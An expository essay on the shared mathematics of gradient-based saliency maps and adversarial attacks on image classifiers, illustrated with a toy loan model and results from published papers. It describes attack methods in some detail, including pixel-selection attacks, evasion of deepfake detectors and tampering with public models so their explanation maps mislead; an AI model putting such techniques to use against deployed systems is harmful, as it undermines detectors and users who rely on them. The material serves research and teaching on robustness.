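# The shared methods of saliency explanations and adversarial attacks

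## Explaining a decision and attacking it: the basic notions

A saliency explanation identifies which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, mattered to a machine-learning model's decision. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the model makes a mistake. People build explanations to understand models and attacks to find out how easily models fail. The two subjects developed in largely separate literatures, but their methods are much the same. Both use the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel or an income changes slightly. Both also often amount to a search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

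Two everyday cases are enough to introduce the vocabulary: a bank whose software turns down a loan, and a postal service whose software reads handwritten digits. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) works through both, because the loan is a favourite example in research on explanations and the digit is a favourite in research on attacks.

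### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the decision. For a loan, the features might be income, debt and years in employment. For an image of a digit, they are the brightness values of the pixels. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is therefore a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns ten scores, one for each digit. Neural networks usually end with the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that users can read as probabilities. The score is the number before that conversion. Much of the literature calls it a logit, including *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a paper on attacking image classifiers. When there are only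 two outcomes, one score is enough. For example, the bank lends if the score is zero or above and refuses otherwise.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Freiesleben draws one for a loan model with two features, salary and number of pets. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is narrowly rejected, and could get the loan by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. The number of pets is a bad reason to grant a loan, but a model that has learned the wrong pattern from its training data may use it, and the boundary alone can't be used to tell this bad reason from a good one.

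With 784 features, the boundary cannot be drawn, and most of the space on either side of it contains no realistic inputs. An image with random pixel values is grey noise, but the classifier still returns ten scores for it, one of which is the highest. Realistic inputs occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold. In the pet example, an applicant with minus two pets lies off the manifold, and so, for practical purposes, does one with five million. An applicant with four pets and €29,000 lies on it, even if the training data contain no such person.

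### The size of a change

"Slightly" and "smallest" are defined only relative to a measure of size, and the choice of measure strongly affects what an explanation or an attack looks like. Suppose someone raises one pixel of a digit image by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the other 782 unchanged. The four usual measures, called norms, give four different sizes for this change.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
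|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 |

L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of a general formula, ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where v is the list of changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit is L-infinity, the size of that change. L0 is the number of nonzero changes, and is named like the others by convention although it is not a case of the formula.

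A low L0 budget allows changes to only a few pixels, each as large as the brightness range permits, while a low L-infinity budget allows tiny changes to every pixel. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel's value, a step of one in 255 that no viewer can see. This is about as small as a change to a digital image can be when measured by L-infinity, but it may be close to the largest possible when measured by L0. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm was best and considered none a perfect measure of what looks similar to a person.

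### Attributions and saliency maps

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction. For a refused applicant, it might assign a large negative number to debt and a small positive one to years employed. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the numbers over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. On a handwritten 6, the map might highlight the lower-left stroke, which closes the loop and is missing from a 5.

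The simplest source of such numbers is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to each feature. (Attackers often differentiate the loss instead, the measure of error that training reduces.) There are many other sources, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that the problem is underdetermined. A prediction can be divided among the features in infinitely many ways, so methods have to add conditions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order. A saliency map is therefore evidence about a model under one definition of importance, and two correctly computed maps of the same decision can disagree.

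Some researchers explain predictions with sets of features instead of numerical scores. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction. If income and debt together rule out a loan however long the applicant has worked, and neither does so alone, they form a sufficient reason for the refusal.

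### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

An attribution leaves the input unchanged, while adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both involve another input, close to the original, that gets a different decision.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, add that the change is deliberately chosen as a worst case and that the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence. In Freiesleben's postal example, stray dots around a handwritten 0 lead the classifier to read a 5, though a person would still see a 0. In the loan example, the applicant gets the money by reporting two more pets than she owns. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Attacks often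 transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another, so an attacker can develop them on their own model. The obvious defence is adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training so that the model learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it also lowered a network's error on a standard test set of handwritten digits.

A counterfactual explanation describes the closest input that would have received a different decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that they would have got it with £45,000. The applicant learns nothing about the model's internals and does not need to. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that a company could give without disclosing its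 algorithm, and that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. To measure closeness, they suggested an L1 distance with each feature scaled by how much it varies in the data, because L1 tends to leave most features unchanged and an explanation with only one or two changes is easier to follow. They also warned that the closest alternative is not always the most useful, since it may depend on something the applicant cannot change, and recommended offering several.

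Both searches look for what can neutrally be called a minimal edit, the smallest change to an input, under a stated distance, that flips the model's decision. Going by the definitions, an adversarial example differs in that the model must misclassify it, which presupposes a true label. The true label of a handwritten digit is the digit the person wrote, so we can tell whether the dots have fooled the classifier. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 doesn't fool the model, because it makes a different application, which the bank may be right to treat differently.

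### Origins, 2009 to 2017

Gradient saliency maps and adversarial examples of deep networks both appeared in December 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel, and drew the absolute values as a map. This needs only one run of backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to compute derivatives. The largest values tended to fall on the object. With a standard segmentation step added, the maps located objects in a public competition with an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the training labels gave no object positions. Simonyan and colleagues also noted that a large derivative marks a pixel where the least change affects the score the most, which is information an attacker could use too.

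Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, using an optimiser that follows derivatives with respect to the pixels. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. The paper was as much about interpretation as about security. It also found no distinction between single units deep in a network and random mixtures of those units, as one would expect if single units had no special meaning. Two of its authors, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had earlier helped devise visualisation methods that Simonyan and colleagues extended.

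Both papers cite *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which already used the same vector to explain a decision and to edit the input. Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. They tested this on a model that predicts which chemicals cause mutations. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already held responsible had positive gradients, which is decent evidence that the gradient explained something. They also trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights, then moved each digit along the gradient in equal steps towards the other class to show what the gradient meant. Some twos gained the missing strokes and became eights. Some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep inside their own class and the gradient was not recomputed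 along the way. These edits were not meant to fool the classifier, and the added strokes were easy to see.

Research on attacks also began before the work of Szegedy and colleagues, where its history is often said to start. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, used gradients to get malicious inputs past several common types of classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the rise of the subject to ten years earlier.

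Counterfactual explanations came last. In 2017, lawyers were arguing over whether the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a closest possible world from philosophy, where David Lewis had used it to analyse "if" sentences, and pointed to existing methods in the attack literature for computing it.

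### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Nobody can follow a deep network on paper. A loan model with three features is another matter. Let x1 be income, x2 debt and x3 years employed, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

f(x) = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.75.

The bank refuses the loan when the score is below 0. Income counts strongly in the applicant's favour, debt counts against, and years employed help a little. The constant means that the weighted sum of these three features must reach 0.75 for approval, so the decision boundary is the plane on which 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 = 0.75. The applicant has a low income, heavy debt and a moderate number of years employed, represented by x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The score is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1, so the bank refuses the loan.

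Because the model is linear, its derivatives are the same for every applicant. This simplifies the arithmetic but hides a difficulty with deep networks, whose derivatives describe the model only near the input where they are computed. There is also no true label for whether this applicant would have repaid, so the formula alone cannot show whether an edit that wins the loan describes a better borrower or deceives the bank.

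An adviser can search this function for the change that would have secured the applicant's loan, and a fraudster can run the same search to find which entry to falsify. Wachter and colleagues called the attacker's minimal edit "a counterfactual by a different name", though others dispute this. How much do explanation and attack share, starting with the gradient, and where do they differ? Does the difference lie in the mathematics, in the distances and constraints each side uses, or only in how people use the answer?

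## The input gradient as a map and as a direction of attack

One run of backpropagation gives the derivative of a chosen output with respect to every input feature. A saliency map displays the sizes of these derivatives, and the simplest fast attack uses only their signs, changing every feature by the same small amount in a direction set by the sign of its derivative.

Simonyan and colleagues, who map the sizes (for a colour pixel, the largest of its three), start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x it behaves approximately as if it were:

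f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

Here δ is the change to the image, g is the gradient at x, and g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Goodfellow and colleagues apply the same approximation to the loss. Their fast gradient sign method adds a small amount ε to every pixel with a positive derivative and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one:

δ = ε·sign(∇loss).

With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a single step of this kind made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read such digits easily.

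### The best small step under each norm

The signs come from the choice of norm. An attacker who trusts the linear approximation looks for the change δ, of size at most ε, that maximizes g·δ.

If the L-infinity norm measures the size of the perturbation, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. The gain is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Feature i then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total gain is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

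Under an L2 constraint, δ is a vector of length at most ε. The product g·δ is largest when δ has length ε and points along the gradient, so the best step is the normalised gradient times ε, or ε·g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

Under L1, the absolute changes to all the features can sum to at most ε. Each unit of change to feature i gains |gᵢ|, so the attacker should use all of ε on the most sensitive feature. The gain is then ε times the largest |gᵢ|, which is the L-infinity norm of the gradient. If several features tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any split of ε among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

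The gain is always ε times some norm of the gradient, called the dual of the norm that limits the change. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, define the dual norm as

‖g‖* = the maximum of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

the most that a change of size 1 can gain. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, L2 is its own dual, and in general Lp goes with Lq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a smooth loss, the error of this first-order estimate is of order ε², according to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), so halving the step cuts the error to roughly a quarter. The formula also gives the distance to the decision boundary. If the score has to rise by m, the smallest sufficient change has size m/‖g‖*, exactly for a linear model and approximately for any other.

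Dual norms also explain why changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Suppose that all 784 derivatives of a digit image have the same size s. The sign step gains 784·ε·s. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel gains nothing on average and typically moves the score by only 28·ε·s (28 is the square root of 784), because most of the contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that vulnerability should therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the growth rate to the square root of that number, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights on each. They proved the result for untrained networks and found that the growth persisted after training, although strong penalties on large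 gradients weakened it.

A step that is optimal under one norm can be poor under another. When Huang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with changes of equal L2 length, steps along the gradient lowered its accuracy considerably more than steps along the gradient's sign did.

### Contribution and sensitivity in the loan model

The loan score f(x) = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.75 has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). The refused applicant, with income 0.2, debt 0.9 and years employed 0.5, scores −1 and needs 0.

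| Norm limiting the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Smallest change to (income, debt, years) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3.5 | (+0.286, −0.286, +0.286) | 1/3.5 ≈ 0.286 |
| L2 | 2.29 | (+0.381, −0.190, +0.095) | 0.436 |
| L1 | 2 | (+0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

All three changes bring the score to exactly 0. The L1 change can be read as a one-line counterfactual explanation that the bank would have lent if the income had been 0.7 instead of 0.2.

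Another common attribution, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. For this applicant it gives (0.4, −0.9, 0.25), and together with the constant −0.75 they add up to the score of −1. Debt now has the largest entry, while in the gradient itself the largest entry is income. Yet paying off all the debt would raise the score only to −0.1, and the bank would still refuse.

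Both lists are correct. Gradient times input divides up the applicant's score, so it suits someone asking why the score is so low. The gradient shows how a small change in each input would affect the score, which an applicant needs to know when planning a new application.

Gradient times input also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the bank records debt on a scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and lowers the constant to −1.75 to compensate. The gradient and every applicant's score stay the same. But this applicant's debt is now recorded as −0.1, so its contribution changes from −0.9 to +0.1. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the effect with two networks that compute the same function on digit images, one with pixels from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels from −1 to 0. The networks had identical gradient maps but different maps of gradient times input.

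### One class score or a contrast between classes

With ten digit classes, maps and attacks usually differentiate different quantities. Recent work on maps, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), still uses the score of a single class, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Attackers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. If fⱼ is the score of class j, pⱼ its probability after the softmax, and c the true class, then

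loss = −f_c + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

∇loss = −∇f_c + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ = Σ pⱼ(∇fⱼ − ∇f_c), with the last sum over the classes other than c.

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Each term in the final sum is the direction that raises a rival class's score relative to the true class's score, and rivals with higher probabilities get more weight. If a pixel raises all ten scores equally, its entry in this gradient is zero, but it can still be the brightest point on a map of one score.

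Simonyan and colleagues explained their preference for the score when describing a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and the images they got that way were less distinct. When explaining a decision, however, the comparison with other classes may be what the user needs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example using Grad-CAM, a method that builds its map from gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The map for the "tiger cat" score wrongly highlighted a boxer dog. Differentiating the probability instead removes such regions, because it subtracts the other classes' maps from the cat's map.

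### Changing the map without changing the decision

A more basic objection to maps of a single score is that they can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the added amount can also be a function of the input, h(x). Adding h(x) to every score doesn't change the probabilities, the loss, the gradient of the loss, or any attack that uses them, but it changes the gradient of each score by ∇h. Since h can be any function, the map can be made to show almost anything.

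The loan model illustrates this if the bank keeps two scores, 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.75 for approval and 0 for refusal, and chooses the outcome with the higher score. Subtracting 2·x1 from both changes the approval score to −x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.75 and the refusal score to −2·x1. Every applicant still gets the same decision with the same probability, and the smallest change under L1 that gets our applicant the loan is still an income rise of 0.5. But the gradient of the approval score is now (0, −1, 0.5), so the map gives income a value of zero.

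In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a well-known image classifier, by adding ten times the summed activity in the top-left position of a late layer to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then lit up the top-left corner, whether they were meant to locate a football or a maze. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could tamper with a model in a public repository this way, and that users would hardly notice because its output probabilities would stay the same.

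Two networks can make identical decisions with identical confidence and still have different maps for the same class score, so such a map does not simply explain the decision. It must also reflect something else, which Srinivas and Fleuret propose is a model of what images in the class look like. One can read a class score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images, and its gradient then points towards images that the network treats as more typical of the class.

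To test the idea, they trained networks on small photographs from 100 classes, with penalties that moved this implicit density closer to the real data or further from it. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. The rankings were better when the density was closer to the data. More surprisingly, gradients from those networks also identified the dispensable pixels of an ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This result fits the proposal well and is hard to reconcile with treating a gradient map as a description of one particular model. Matching the data more closely also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

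The argument proves that a misleading map is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why maps in practice look as sensible as they do. One remedy is to differentiate a quantity that the added function cannot affect, such as the log-probability or the difference between two scores. With only two classes, that gradient lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss, so the repaired map shows the direction of attack.

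### Where the linear approximation fails

Both uses of the gradient rely on the model being roughly linear near the input, and they tend to go wrong together.

Saturation is the simplest case. Suppose a bank counts income only up to 0.6. For an applicant with 0.8, the derivative with respect to income is zero, even if income is the main reason for the approval. The map leaves income blank, and a one-step attack leaves it unchanged, although a large enough fall in income would reverse the decision. One way to address this problem is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input.

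The softmax also saturates. When a model gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the other classes' probabilities add up to 0.001, and the gradient of the loss shrinks accordingly. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, some of them missing, differentiates the score instead of the loss. The score avoids this saturation, but the added function can change its gradient. The loss saturates but is unaffected by the added function. A difference between two scores avoids both problems. Uniform shrinking does not affect the sign step, which ignores sizes, unless the derivatives become so small that they round to zero or, as Srinivas and Fleuret warn, noise left over from training swamps them.

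Most image networks also have noisy gradients. They consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each score is made up of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border to the next, so a tiny change to the image can alter the map abruptly. Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis that many maps look speckled because irrelevant features also activate some ReLUs and so have nonzero derivatives. A common way to reduce the noise is to average the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), methods of this kind work by substituting a smoother function for the network. Strictly speaking, the cleaner map therefore shows the gradient of that function rather than the network's.

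It is less clear how much these borders matter to an attacker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more of them along the sign step than in random directions, and concluded that the linear account of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage attacks did in their experiments. I see no contradiction, because a function can bend slightly at many borders without its overall slope changing much.

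A gradient can become useless even when the decision boundary barely moves. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a fast, shallow ripple to the loss. Adding a similar ripple, 0.01·sin(1000·x3), to the loan score changes no applicant's score by more than 0.01, but the derivative with respect to years employed now swings between −9.5 and 10.5. For our applicant it is about −8.3. The map therefore ranks years employed far above income, and the sign method lowers years employed when it should raise them. The step of 0.286 per feature, which used to reach the boundary, now leaves the score at about −0.29.

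When a defence works by spoiling the gradient like this, researchers call it gradient masking. The model looks robust because gradient attacks fail, but the adversarial examples still exist. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An attacker can still find the examples with the gradient of a smooth approximation, such as the original formula in the case of the rippled loan model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues used this approach in 2018 to get past all the leading defences that relied on masking.

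### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

Using a gradient map as an explanation assumes that features with large derivatives matter more to the prediction than features with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives. They made two versions of the dataset, one keeping only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained a fresh network on each version and subtracted the test accuracy of the bottom-k% network from that of the top-k% network. If the assumption holds, the difference should be positive, whereas a random ranking would give zero on average.

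For small networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers and no better than random on pictures of clothing. The results were worse for large networks. For ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, the difference was negative on both sets of photographs whenever k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more informative. Three other designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at k = 20%, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15. Shah and colleagues repeated the ResNet tests with the gradient of the loss, and the difference was still negative when k was below 30%. Adding the same function to every score cannot explain this result, because it does not change the loss.

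The test assumes that the fresh networks learn the same features as the original, which nobody can check on ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew the relevant pixels. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

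They attribute this to the gradient picking up features from other images in the dataset. When they always put the digit in the top block, the maps highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Each input in that dataset has several blocks, with the signal in one block from the first half. For a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, the loss gradient can have the same size in every block where the signal might have appeared and be zero in the others.

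The gradient in the uninformative block is correct. The network has learned to respond to digits in either position, so a small change towards a digit in that block would also affect the score. Shah and colleagues grant that this is natural in hindsight, but warn that a user will take the highlighted pattern for a reason behind the prediction. The pattern does not mislead an attacker, because pixels that played no part in the original decision can still help to overturn it.

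## Attacks that use importance scores to choose which pixels or words to change

An attacker with an L0 budget can change only a limited number of pixels and so must choose which ones, unlike an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. For a linear model, the attacker can find the best choice by multiplying each derivative by the distance the feature can still move in the helpful direction, then starting with the largest product. The refused loan applicant needs 1 more point. Raising income from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 would gain 1.6, clearing the debt would gain 0.9, and raising years employed to its maximum would gain 0.25, so only income can reverse the decision on its own. In a deep network, each edit changes the derivatives, so the attacker has to rank the features again every time.

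### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted saliency maps, which had until then been a visualisation tool, to this kind of attack. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and wants it to output a particular wrong label, the target class t.

The attack first computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a digit classifier it has 784 rows and ten columns. The attack then gives each pixel i a score:

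S(i) = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, with the sum over all classes j other than t.

Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The score is zero if ∂F_t/∂xᵢ is negative, because brightening the pixel would lower the target class's output, or if the sum is positive, because brightening it would raise the combined output of the other classes. The attack brightens the pixel with the highest score, recomputes the Jacobian for the edited image and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed the maximum allowed number of pixels. Reversing both inequalities gives a score for choosing pixels to darken.

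Very few single pixels pass both tests, so in practice the attack scores pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and a second with −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one test, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, pass both and give the pair a score of 26.55. Scoring pairs takes more computation, because a digit image contains about 307,000 of them and the count grows with the square of the number of pixels.

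Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 30,000 digits as each of the nine wrong digits, setting every chosen pixel to full brightness and changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead worked in only 64.7% of attempts. The bright dots are easy to see, but participants in an online study still correctly named 90% of digits with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

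Whitening 100 random pixels might also confuse a digit classifier, so a success rate of 97% alone does not show that the map identified good pixels to change. Two other results from Papernot and colleagues are more informative. When they ran the attack on a completely black image, it produced clearly recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. For those classes at least, the high-scoring pixels formed strokes that a person would also associate with the digit. The researchers also found that the share of pixels with a nonzero score at the first step was a fair predictor of how hard it would be to turn one digit into another.

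### Probabilities or raw scores

If the Fⱼ are probabilities, they add up to 1, so the other classes lose whatever the target gains. The formula's two tests are then equivalent, and the score is the square of the target's derivative. Papernot and colleagues instead used the outputs of the layer before the softmax, because the softmax made the derivatives extreme.

When the map is computed from raw scores, adding the same function to every class score can again change the map without changing any decision. In the two-score version of the loan model, the refusal score is always 0, so the second factor in the formula is zero for every feature and the attack stops without changing any of them. If the bank subtracts x1 from both scores, income gets a score of 1 × 1 = 1 and the attack correctly selects it.

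Probabilities avoid this problem but can saturate. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) compared probabilities with raw scores, counting for each image only the target class that took the fewest steps. On an undefended digit classifier, the attack changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with raw scores. They then trained the classifier with defensive distillation, another case of gradient masking, which pushes the derivatives of the probabilities towards zero. Against this classifier, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of images and the raw-score version succeeded on all of them.

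Wiyatno and Xu also dropped the requirement to fix a target class and a direction of change in advance. Their "maximal" version searches all classes and both directions, brightening and darkening, for the best pair of pixels to change. It needed to change 14.1 pixels on the undefended classifier.

### Better maps, and the cost of a smaller edit

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, noticed that the original formula gives equal weight to every rival class, meaning every class other than the attacker's target. Suppose the first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, all the others have 0, and the attacker wants the model to choose the second class. Only the first class has much probability to lose, yet the derivatives of the other rivals influence the map just as much. Their weighted version multiplies each rival's derivative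 by that rival's probability. Their Taylor version also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by how far the pixel's value can still change, as in the loan calculation above.

All three versions attacked the same accurate LeNet with the same pixel budget. On test digits, the original succeeded in 87.34% of attempts, the weighted version in 96.98% and the Taylor version in 98.68%. The original changed 44.6 pixels on average, the weighted version 38.1 and the Taylor version 35.5. The original succeeded less often than in 2015 because this network is better; on a less accurate one it reached 96.7%. Only the map differed between versions, so this is clear evidence that the importance score affects the result. Part of the Taylor version's gain, though, comes from not wasting edits on pixels that are already bright.

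The main competitor is Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with a successful attack that may change any pixel, restores the pixels whose changes matter least, and repeats until it can't restore any more. Combey and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Attack | Success | Average number of values changed | Time in seconds |
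|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Weighted map | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Taylor map | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal weighted map | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack found the smallest edits but took three days, nearly 400 times as long as the Taylor map. The gap in edit size was wider when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about 25 values per image and the Taylor map about 37. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour and a half to produce nine altered versions of one photograph, while the Taylor map took 100 seconds. A saliency map is a quick way to find a small edit, but the edit can be 50% larger than one found by a slower search. The speed advantage does not extend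 to large photographs, where the pair search becomes impractical but Carlini and Wagner's attack still works.

### Masking a gradient step

A more recent attack uses the saliency map to decide how far each pixel should move. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, set out to make deepfake detectors accept synthetic faces as real. One part of their attack repeats the sign step, but multiplies it by a mask:

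new image = current image + α · sign(∇loss) × M, where M = |∇loss| at the original image.

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and α is the step size. If the search starts from the original image, the first masked sign step is a step along the gradient, the best small step under L2, because a derivative's sign times its size is the derivative itself. In the loan model, with the mask scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the mask changes a step of size ε from (1, −1, 1)·ε to (1, −0.5, 0.25)·ε. The gain falls from 3.5ε to 2.625ε, though the masked step gains more per unit of L2 length. When the only limit is on the largest single change, a mask of this kind can make the change less visible but cannot improve the first-order gain.

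The results fit this account. On its own, the masked attack fooled two detectors 43.8% and 35.1% of the time, while Ho and colleagues' unmasked attack fooled them 98.2% and 97.6% of the time. The masked images stayed closer to the originals, averaging 82.1 on a similarity index where 100 means identical, compared with 67.5 for the unmasked images. But the unmasked attack also used several other techniques, including gradients averaged over multiple models, so the difference in success is not all due to the mask. It is also unclear whether targeting salient pixels preserved the images' appearance. Smaller steps across the whole image, or a mask with the same values shuffled, might have worked as well, but Ho and colleagues tested neither.

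*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution more narrowly, to finish an attack. When the attacked image must be saved with whole-number pixel values, it uses integrated gradients to choose which pixels to adjust.

### One pixel and no gradient

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel without using a saliency map or derivatives. Each candidate edit consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search method, differential evolution, starts with 400 candidates, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). It repeatedly combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that work better, judging them only by the network's output probabilities.

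On the competition site Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues could move 68.36% of the images into at least one wrong class. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figure was 16.04%. The famous first figure depends heavily on the test set. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for three networks on the original CIFAR-10 images.

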